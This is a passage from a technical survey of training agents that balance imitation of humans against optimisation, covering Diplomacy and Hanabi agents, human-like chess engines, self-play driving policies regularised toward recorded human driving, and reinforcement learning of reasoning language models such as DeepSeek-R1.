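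The program doesn't have to use the same weight for itself as for the other players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the extremes. If every player, including the program, has a very high λ, the program only imitates. If the others have a high λ and the program's own is zero, it plays the best response to a population of imitators. If every λ is zero, all the players optimise and the result is an ordinary equilibrium. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes a range of weights for the other players and uses a low weight to choose its own orders.

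Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in an Elo rating of all participants. This is much stronger evidence that Diplodocus plays well among people than a score against imitation policies would be, because the people could respond to the program in ways that would not have been predicted from their recorded games. The tournament scores don't measure how closely Diplodocus resembles human players, and it is meant to understand them better than it resembles them.

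*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the equivalent method to Hanabi. The standard way to build a partner for people is to clone human play, then use reinforcement learning to train a second program to score as well as possible alongside the clone. But the second program can learn odd moves that happen to make the clone respond well. A human partner won't know what these moves mean and may give up on the game.

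The method first generates games by searching with several penalty weights, then trains a network on those games with the weight as an input. This produced one model that could imitate players of different strengths. The original clone averaged 19.7 points when playing with itself, while the new model averaged between 21.8 at a weight of 10 and 22.7 at a weight of 1. The method then repeats the process with the improved model, but always measures the penalty from the original clone so that the model does not gradually drift away from human conventions.

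In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to train a partner for this model. The partner chose the action that maximised the sum of its expected score and λ times the log of its probability under the human clone. A small λ is enough to make the partner prefer the action a person would be more likely to choose when two actions have nearly the same expected score, but not enough to outweigh a large difference in score.

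The third stage adds search during play to catch serious errors in situations that training never covered. A high penalty keeps the program close to the partner from the second stage rather than to the human clone, so checking how human the final play is would require another comparison with people.

Hu and colleagues report that the finished agent did better than human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers. It also did better with expert partners than an agent trained by the standard method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduces a Hanabi benchmark in which agents play with human-like stand-ins built from a large set of human games. It finds that coordination is still difficult, and acknowledges that the final test of the stand-ins would be to have agents play with real people.

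### Better imitators and the clock

Imitation policies have improved since these experiments. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one that accounts for both players' ratings and predicts moves better than the old models for almost every combination of ratings. Maia-3 (2026) has a published accuracy of 57.1% without any search. It was the strongest published predictor of human moves when *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compared it with the paper's own model.

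That figure comes from different test games than the searching Maia's 54.3%, so the two aren't directly comparable. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) provides a fairer comparison. Its program, Allie, is a network similar to a language model, trained on 91 million games, that reads the whole sequence of moves and not only the current position. On the same test positions, Allie's network matched 55.7% of human moves without search, and the Maia model nearest to the players' rating matched 51.6%. This 4.1-point improvement is almost four times what search added to the 1900 model. Search may therefore have given Maia some information that a better network can get from the position and the moves before it.

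Allie still uses search when it plays. Its network also predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the move, and the program sets the number of playouts in proportion, with an average of 50. It hardly searches before an obvious recapture and searches longer at a critical moment. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on Lichess in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. With this adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points across players rated from 1000 to 2600, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%. Against players rated around 2500, adaptive search came much closer to an even match than the network alone did, and closer than ordinary search with the same total number of playouts. So even a much better imitator needed search to play as well as the strongest people.

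Allie searches longer in some positions because a network has learned that people take longer there, whereas a person thinks longer because the position is difficult. Allie's thinking times are therefore not evidence that it thinks as people do. It does go further than the programs Pylyshyn rejected, which only print a human response time beside the answer, because its predicted time determines how much work the search does. The network's estimates were also flawed. According to Dziwniel and Lu, players reported that the program took too long in positions with only one reasonable move.

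Another gap in both Maia and Allie is that their move predictions don't account for how much time the player has left. Dziwniel and Lu trained two otherwise identical networks on Lichess games and gave one of them the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves. Over 1.5 million test positions, the network with this information matched 56.2% of players' moves, compared with 55.5% for the other. The difference grew to 2.4 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their time left.

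The difference between the models with and without a clock is clearer in the size of their errors. Human moves lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, by Stockfish's estimate) when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The model without a clock played worse than people who had plenty of time and about 15 centipawns better than people who had almost none, as a single policy averaged over both situations would. The average loss of the model with a clock was within a few centipawns of the human average throughout.

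To check that the clock itself caused the mistakes, and not the kind of position that arises late in a game, Dziwniel and Lu took positions in which a player had almost no time left and changed only the clock reading given to the model. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, and the model blundered in 11.4% when given the real clock reading. When the reading showed plenty of time instead, the model's rate fell to 9.0%. The model therefore makes more mistakes under time pressure, as people do, but because it has learned to imitate hurried moves, not because it is short of time itself.

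Their larger model also outperformed Maia-3, by 0.4 points under Maia-3's own test conditions and by 4.9 points when players were nearly out of time, a situation Maia-3's training data leave out. They have not tested whether people playing against the model find it more human.

None of this work on the clock used search, but it bears on how to set the weight. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved the 1900 model's predictions by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with fifteen extra seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of 0.6. They left out moves made with under 30 seconds remaining. If people look ahead less as their time runs out, a single c_puct for the whole game will be too low at the end or too high at the start. A designer could raise c_puct as the clock runs down and compare the resulting blunder rate with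 people's at each stage.

### Whether the search resembles human planning

Search helped more for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more. At its best setting, it improved the match with human moves by 0.2 points for the 1100 model, 0.5 for the 1500 model and 1.1 for the 1900 model. The best c_puct was 5 for the first two models and 2 for the third, so giving more weight to the results of looking ahead worked better for the strongest players. Search also helped more when players had longer to think.

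All three findings have another explanation. Stronger players choose better moves, and so do players with more time. Anything that makes a model's moves somewhat better should therefore bring them closer to those players' moves, whether or not the model chooses moves the way they do. Jacob and colleagues found that search helped each model even more at predicting players above its own rating band. They suggest that search changes a model's play in a way that resembles how people's play changes as they improve. This claim concerns the direction in which the moves shift, and it would hold just as well if people improved mainly by recognising more patterns.

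The Hanabi work shows how different processes can produce the same moves. In their first stage, Hu and colleagues used search to produce games and then trained a network to play the same way without searching. Someone who had only a record of the moves could easily conclude that the network was planning ahead. A chess program's match with human moves could likewise be mistaken for evidence that it chooses moves the way humans do.

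*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a player's decision. Adding tree search gives Maia a decision process, but engineers developed that process for strong play. The search records every line it examines, so researchers could compare those lines with the ones players mention when thinking aloud, or with the squares they look at.

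Thinking time could also test whether a program chooses moves the way people do, provided it hasn't learned the times from people. Jacob and colleagues always used 50 playouts in their chess searches, so the length of those searches can't predict how long people think. Allie matches human thinking times because it was trained on them. A search could instead stop when more playouts are unlikely to change its choice. Russek and colleagues found that players think longer in positions where further thought is more useful. If, when the program and the person chose the same move, the number of playouts predicted how long the person took, that would be evidence of a similar method that the moves alone can't provide.

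## Training drivers by self-play with a penalty for unhuman driving

Driving is more like Diplomacy than chess, because everyone moves at once and each driver relies on the habits of the others. Researchers have tried the same method as in Diplomacy, self-play with a penalty for departing from an imitation policy, and have measured how much recorded driving the imitation policy needs.

### Why self-play alone goes wrong on the road

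A driver that trains with copies of itself only has to coordinate with those copies. If they all keep left, or all keep right, none of them crash, so they score no better for picking the side that local people use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow. Their drivers trained without the penalty collided in 4.0% of drives when copies controlled every car, and in 24.2% when the other cars replayed recorded human driving in the same scenes.

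Developers can try to write the missing conventions into the score, but this takes a lot of work. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving system from 2025, needed nine individually tuned reward terms. Their method uses a much simpler score and relies on a penalty for unhuman driving to teach the conventions.

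### The method step by step

1. **Recover the human actions.** The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains nine-second traffic scenes recorded by sensors on Waymo's cars. It gives positions, so a program works out which action would have taken the car from each position to the next. Both studies use only the recording car, whose track has the least noise.
2. **Fit the imitation policy Q** to these situations and actions by behavioural cloning, then freeze it.
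3. **Train a new policy P by self-play.** Copies of P control the cars in a recorded scene. Each starts where a recorded car started and has to reach that car's last recorded position. In the 2026 study, arriving scores 1, and a collision or leaving the road scores −1.
4. **Add the penalty.** In every situation P reaches, the program computes the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the next action, and training reduces it along with the driving errors.

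The fourth step gives P guidance even in situations that the human drivers never encountered, although Q's output may be unreliable there. Since the penalty applies only to P's choice of action, it does little to keep P out of such situations.

Both studies penalise D(Q‖P), which discourages P from eliminating anything Q does, including its mistakes. Suppose Q leaves the road at some bend 10% of the time and loses 1 point each time. If we treat the bend as a single choice and give the penalty a weight of 0.075, the best policy under D(Q‖P) still leaves the road 0.7% of the time. Under D(P‖Q), it would leave the road about twice in ten million attempts.

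### First results with 30 minutes of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained on 200 scenes and used 30 minutes of recorded driving for Q. Their simulator was slow, so 140 million steps took about five days on one GPU. They tried nine penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.2 and got the best overall results at 0.06. The table shows how the drivers did in 10,000 unseen scenes, each controlling one randomly chosen car while the other cars replayed recorded human driving.

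| Driver | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76% | 9% | 15% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with the replayed cars, but only brought them down to the imitation policy's level. Many more cars arrived than under that policy. On the training scenes, the penalised drivers also stayed much closer to the recorded human paths than the unpenalised ones, with an error of 0.54 compared with 1.32, though their arrival rate was about one percentage point lower.

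The averages understate the penalty's effect on cars whose paths cross, because most recorded cars never cross another car's path. Among cars with at least one crossing path, 40% to 65% collided when trained without the penalty. Training with the penalty resulted in a collision rate only 5 to 8 points higher than in self-play, however many paths crossed.

It is less clear whether the penalty makes drivers safer among copies of themselves. In the main runs, penalised drivers collided in 6.4% of self-play drives in unseen scenes and unpenalised drivers in 8.9%. A check with ten random seeds and 50 scenes gave the opposite result, 5.0% with the penalty and 3.3% without. The penalty improved safety much more among replayed human drivers, which fits the idea that it mainly teaches drivers to anticipate people.

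The imitation data contained many errors. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recovered human actions in the simulator, over 12% of randomly chosen cars left the road, partly because the simulator allowed only 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. The penalised drivers did not copy most of these errors, but the share leaving the road rose with the penalty weight, as expected from a penalty on D(Q‖P).

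### A stronger model of human driving

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small imitation policy with a version of SMART, a model that predicts each vehicle's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained SMART on about 500,000 scenes. It takes the whole scene as input, while the learner gets only what is within 50 metres and has about a fiftieth as many parameters. Because SMART gives a separate prediction for every car at every moment, the penalty can show which car did something odd and when, which is much more specific feedback than a crash at the end of a drive.

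They scored the drivers on the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark, which simulates each scene 32 times and measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances to other vehicles and road positions are, given the simulated ones. Self-play without a penalty scored 0.710, self-play with a small cloned policy 0.716, and self-play with the large model 0.741. The large model itself scored 0.766 but ran at about a tenth of the speed, which matters to developers who want simulated traffic to test self-driving software.

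The large model's advantage over the small one may be partly due to the penalty weight. Training with the cloned policy became unstable at weights above 0.01, while weights up to 1.0 could be used with the large model. Clones trained on little data can make very confident predictions. The clone in the 2024 study had an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 6.5 for choosing at random among its actions. If Q is overconfident, small, sensible departures from it can incur a very large penalty.

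Chang and colleagues penalised D(P‖Q), the reverse of the order in the other two studies. They also tried rewarding each action by ln Q, its log probability under the large model. The two are closely related:

D(P‖Q) = −E_P[ln Q] − H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of the trained policy. Rewarding ln Q alone leaves this term out, so the policy earns more by always taking the most probable human action, and it loses the variety of human driving. Entropy did fall in training. When added to a reward for reaching the goal, the ln Q reward gave a realism of 0.69, and the KL penalty gave 0.73. With the KL penalty, the reward for reaching the goal was no longer needed, and removing it raised realism to 0.74.

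The model of human driving didn't need to be very good. With a much smaller version of SMART that scored only 0.636, the trained drivers still reached 0.732. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model serves as a soft guide, and that the learner improves on it through self-play.

They also found that the benchmark can mark down good driving, because it measures realism as similarity to the recording, including the recording's faults. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated car carried straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road throughout but got a low map score because it hadn't turned. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, so a simulated car scored better if it crashed too.

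### How little human data is enough

The 2026 study used a simulator that could run 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues trained imitation policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving and used each one as Q in a separate self-play run. They compared the resulting policies with versions of SMART trained on similar amounts of data and on the full 52-day dataset. The table covers 10,000 held-out scenes in which one car drove among replays of recorded human driving. A clean arrival means the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

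| Driver | Recorded driving | Clean arrivals | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | none | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART (imitation) | 30 minutes | 37.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
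| | 30 hours | 60.1% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of driving data, the penalised drivers caused a third as many collisions as the unpenalised ones and fewer than half as many as SMART, which was trained on 2,500 times as much data. Training the penalised drivers on more data made no clear difference, since the margins of error on the at-fault rates are 0.2 to 0.3 points.

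Clean arrivals hardly changed, however. The penalised drivers left the road more often, and with 30 minutes of data they were in more collisions that counted as the other car's fault (1.3% compared with 0.6%). A car counts as at fault if it is moving towards a vehicle in front of it. Slower drivers may get hit from behind more often by recorded cars that cannot brake.

The training also used human data beyond the 30 minutes of driving. The roads, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, which add up to 125 hours of traffic. With the 30-minute imitation policy and only 10 such scenes, the at-fault rate was 14%. The study shows that a system needs few recorded human actions if it has plenty of realistic situations to practise in, and these situations are cheaper to collect than the actions.

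Realism rose from 0.680 without the penalty to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and stayed there with more. SMART, trained on the full dataset, reached 0.755 despite driving worse. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the imitation policy limits realism. The penalty's weight could also limit it. They kept the weight at 0.075 throughout and report no results for other values, so we can't tell from this study whether more data would help at a higher weight.

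### What the penalty corrected

The largest change was in speed. Unpenalised drivers finished in 3.8 seconds on average and penalised ones in 6.4. Part of the hurry comes from the training algorithm, which discounts the reward for arriving by 1% for every tenth of a second. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points and after 6.4 seconds 0.53. Drivers therefore score higher by rushing, although speed was not an explicit goal and people mostly want to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible.

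The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the average sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the videos, the unpenalised drivers swerved around the replayed cars and squeezed through gaps, while the penalised drivers kept a greater distance, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

Collisions caused by penalised drivers were usually milder. The car's speed changed by more than 15 mph in 23.3% of unpenalised drivers' collisions and 2.0% of penalised drivers' collisions. The paper lists these percentages beside totals of 213 and 62 at-fault collisions, but no whole number of collisions out of those totals gives either percentage. The percentages would match 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51, so the comparison may rest on few severe crashes.

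### What it did not correct

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the drivers on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other paths most often. The at-fault collision rate was 4.9% without the penalty, between 2.1% and 2.8% with the penalty and at least 30 minutes of data, and 2.7% for SMART, which was trained on the full dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues say that the penalised drivers keep the same margins over both alternatives in these scenes, but they no longer do clearly better than SMART on at-fault collisions. They still arrive cleanly in at least 93% of drives, compared with 43% for SMART.

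The benefit is also smaller when the other cars react. When the other cars in the same 200 scenes followed simple rules to keep a safe gap, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without the penalty, 2.8% with 30 minutes of data and 3.6% with 3 hours. This suggests that some of the gain depends on how the other cars behave, but it doesn't refute the results with replays, because the rule-following cars aren't human either.

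The failures may occur partly because short scenes contain few difficult encounters to learn from. Suggested remedies include practising hard scenes more often and letting the imitation policy drive some of the other cars.

Human replays are a weak substitute for people. They can't slow down for a hesitant driver or take advantage of one, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Drivers trained directly against replays had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3% when tested with replays, lower than any penalised driver's, but did worse with copies of themselves. None of the three studies tested the trained drivers with people, whereas the Diplomacy agents played against 62 people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest virtual reality as a next step. The recorded driving used for Q came from expert drivers in Waymo's cars, so "human-like" here means similar to those drivers.

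Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the penalty makes driving more human-like, or how the learner corrects the imitation policy's mistakes. The imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of data arrived cleanly in only 37% of drives, yet the driver penalised for straying from it did so in 97%. The formulas explain part of this. When an action leads to a crash, the score outweighs the penalty, and when several actions are equally safe, the penalty determines which one the driver takes. The formulas don't explain why the imitation policy's own competence matters so little. The policy trained on 30 hours of data arrived cleanly in 67% of drives, but was hardly a better guide. Perhaps the imitation policy only has to convey ordinary habits of speed and spacing, and half an hour of driving contains plenty of examples of those.

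### Restricting movements instead of penalising them

Guo and colleagues forbade unhuman movements outright by restricting their robot hands to a fixed set of human-style movements. The set came from about 22 demonstrations per task, in segments of up to nine actions, and a neural network adapted each chosen segment to the current position. This method has no penalty weight to adjust, and the agent cannot make a movement outside the set even if it would score higher. The agent can still choose whichever movement in the set scores best, even if people would rarely choose it.

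The restriction lowered the strongest learner's average success rate over the four tasks from 68% to 52%, and its success rate in hammering from 100% to 56%. Two weaker learners improved, from 14% to 39% and from 19% to 28%, probably because with the fixed set they had to search much less for useful movements.

Nineteen people then watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. They picked the strongest restricted agent 39% of the time and its unrestricted version 24%. Indistinguishable behaviour would give 50%, so people could still tell the difference somewhat more often than not. In a second test, which also paired agents with each other, viewers preferred the restricted agent in 71% of its comparisons and the human in 74%. The unrestricted agent opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one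 viewer complained that it "performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely".

The strongest learner succeeded 52% of the time with segments of nine actions, compared with 25% with single actions, and the longer segments also looked more human on most measures. In traffic, long segments would be dangerous if the driver had to finish each one before reacting. At ten actions per second, nine actions take 0.9 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 12 metres in that time. Very short segments are safer but capture little of a person's style. Chang and colleagues also built their drivers' actions from recorded human movements, using 0.2-second pieces. With rewards but no penalty, their drivers scored only 0.70 for realism.

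## Language models that learn to reason

In the driving studies, the imitation policy learned from recordings of real drivers. A language model learns from text, some of it written by other language models, and goes through separate stages of imitation and optimisation. It is not clear from the text or the stages whose problem solving the finished model resembles.

### Where each objective enters

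Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This amounts to behavioural cloning of the people who wrote the text. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model its reasoning systems are built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Most developers then fine-tune the model on worked solutions. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the log probability of every token in a solution, given the problem and the tokens before it. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the developer now chooses what the model imitates.

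Reinforcement learning trains the model using a score. The model writes its own solution to a maths problem, and a program compares the final answer with the known one. The solution scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, whatever steps led to the answer.

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses, samples a group of solutions to the same problem. It gives each solution an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 out of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right solutions more likely and the tokens in wrong solutions less likely, even those that belong to good steps. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

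The original form of GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. This is the mixed objective with the reference model as Q. But a Q that predicts text very well may still be a poor model of how people solve problems, because people mostly publish finished solutions. DeepSeek argues that the answers people write often leave out reflection and verification. A mathematician may try several approaches and write up only the last, so a perfect imitation of the write-up would contain little of the search.

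Machine-written text adds to the problem. DeepSeek pretrained only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include any synthetic text, but it found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. A model kept close to V3-Base is therefore kept close to a mixture of human and chatbot writing, in unknown proportions. Centaur was fine-tuned on recorded human choices, but the Llama model it is built on may have been trained on a similar mixture.

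### Reasoning learned from scores alone

DeepSeek tested how far a model could get with no imitation after pretraining. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions, rewarding right answers and a format that puts the reasoning before the answer. The company hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers became much longer. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the model came to use them five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

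The paper takes this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. Part of the explanation could simply be that longer answers leave more room for any word, including "wait". At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

Reinforcement learning may not have created this way of reasoning either. DeepSeek notes that V3-Base was pretrained on a large volume of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This fits the closed-form solution for a KL penalty, in which the score only reweights outputs that Q already produces.

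R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek suspects that the switching came from the pretraining data, which are mostly in those two languages. Mixing languages did not lower the score, because an answer is equally correct in any mixture of the two.

### Making the reasoning readable

DeepSeek then trained a more readable model, R1, in stages that alternate imitation and optimisation:

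1. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these solutions.
2. It trained this model by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.
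3. It sampled about 600,000 correct and readable solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, adding rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

The table gives the percentage scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese maths competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

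| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 (imitation) | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After stage 2 (reinforcement) | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After stage 3 (imitation) | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 (reinforcement) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

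After imitating the rewritten solutions, the model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes this to the small dataset. Later training closed the gap on AIME, but R1 remained 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 points below it on GPQA. These differences can't be attributed to readability alone, because R1 also learned writing, translation and other skills during training.

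DeepSeek separately tested the effect of the language reward in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's data. Without the reward, the model's reasoning increasingly mixed languages. The reward kept the language consistent and, at least in this small model, had little effect on accuracy, which stayed about the same in maths and fell slightly in coding. However, the reward is a very limited measure of legibility, because it only counts words in the right language, and a meaningless string of such words would receive the full score.

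R1's human-sounding style was largely a product decision. DeepSeek found that users preferred reasoning that reads like a person's own thoughts, so it had the examples written in the first person. R1 often uses "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The paper warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and states that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show human-like intelligence. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review.

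DeepSeek also shaped how much R1 writes. Its training examples included short chains of thought for very easy sums such as 1 + 1, and none for replies to simple messages such as "hello". On easy problems, these deliberately short examples may partly explain the earlier finding that the length of R1's reasoning predicts how long people take. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* found a weaker correlation in models that had imitated R1, which suggests that examples alone don't explain it.

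*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes part of the first stage's data as reasoning that R1-Zero generated, DeepSeek filtered and human annotators corrected. An annotator can make a machine's solution read like a person's without changing any of its steps, so a model trained on the result learns a human writing style and possibly the machine's choice of steps.

### How the KL penalty faded out

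R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. At that weight, one more right answer offsets 1,000 units of divergence, whereas the imaginary Sudoku solver needed only 13.8 units to go from one success in a million to certain success. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales scores within each group, but a penalty this small can do little to keep the best policy near Q.

Like ProRL, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model, doing so every 400 steps. By the end of training, the penalty was based on a comparison between R1-Zero and a model that had already been through about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also preferred GRPO's form of penalty to one that accumulates over the whole answer, because an accumulating penalty may discourage long reasoning.

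Other developers have removed the penalty entirely. *DAPO* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning with no KL term in the objective. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, lists this omission among DAPO's changes to GRPO and adopts it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) also leave the term out in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, and observe that recent methods increasingly do so.

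These methods keep a different safeguard, called clipping. It compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated the latest batch of samples. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the score favours, the objective gives no incentive to move it further. Clipping slows changes to the model but doesn't limit how much it can change over many batches. If each batch could raise a probability by 20%, a one-in-a-million token could become near certain after 76 batches. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the limit high enough for one batch to make a token 11 times as likely, so 6 batches would be enough.

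Without a KL term, the objective does not reward human-like solutions more than other equally correct ones. Any remaining resemblance to human problem solving comes from the model's starting point, from stopping training before optimisation has changed all of the model's behaviour, and from the worked solutions that developers add.

### Adding worked solutions to reinforcement learning

Developers usually add worked solutions to help a model learn from hard problems, rather than to make its problem solving human-like. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful signal from GRPO, and a solution from a more capable solver provides one.

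Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, puts that solution directly into the group. Each problem gets one solution by R1 and seven by the model in training, and GRPO calculates the advantages over all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's solutions fail, R1's has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others −0.125, so the model learns mainly by imitation. If six of the seven succeed, those six and R1's each have an advantage of 0.125. The balance between imitation and optimisation therefore adjusts to each problem without a schedule.

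LUFFY's basic version multiplies the learning signal from each token of R1's solution by p, the probability that the model already gives that token. Training then reinforces the parts of the solution that the model would have written anyway and neglects the unfamiliar parts, and the variety of the model's outputs collapsed quickly. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced p with p/(p + 0.1), which increases the effect of unlikely tokens.

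A method called CHORD adds the imitation as a separate term. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, train on the loss

L = (1 − μ)·L_GRPO + μ·L_SFT

where μ is the share of imitation and L_GRPO has no KL term, to avoid restricting performance. The usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is a special case in which μ starts at 1 and then drops to 0. In one version of CHORD, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there. In the other, μ can stay at 0.1 throughout, but each token in the expert's solution has a weight of p(1 − p), which is small for tokens the model finds either very likely or very unlikely.

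The formulas show how strongly each method pushes up a token in the expert's solution. They leave out constants such as μ and the advantage, so the columns can be compared only in how this strength varies with p.

| Model's probability for the expert's token (p) | Plain imitation | LUFFY's basic version | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
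| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Plain imitation updates the model most strongly on tokens it would almost never produce. LUFFY's updates are strongest on tokens with a probability of about 8%, and CHORD's on those at about 33%. CHORD's weights thus protect the way the model already reasons, as Zhang and colleagues intended. This would be a drawback for someone trying to teach a model a human method, because the model would hardly learn from the steps where the person differs most from it.

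### What the mixtures achieved

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on about 45,000 problems with R1's solutions. They report average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge that are less like the training problems.

| Training | Maths | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Imitation only | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement only | 45.5% | 57.3% |
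| Reinforcement plus an imitation loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

LUFFY did best in both columns, but on the other tests its lead over reinforcement learning alone was only half a point. The paper's headline 6.2-point advantage on those tests is over an earlier published model. LUFFY's benefit was clearer when the model was too weak for the task. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward collapsed to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

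Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss produced a worse maths solver than either method alone, which is a warning against implementing the mixed objective as a simple sum. The added loss amounts to a penalty on D(Q‖P), with R1 as Q. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble when they kept μ fixed and used no token weights. Small values of μ gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone, and larger values did worse. They suggest that a constant μ pulls the model towards two different ways of reasoning at once.

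Their own experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had a settled, concise style. Its solutions averaged 659 tokens, compared with 6,132 for R1's.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 659 |
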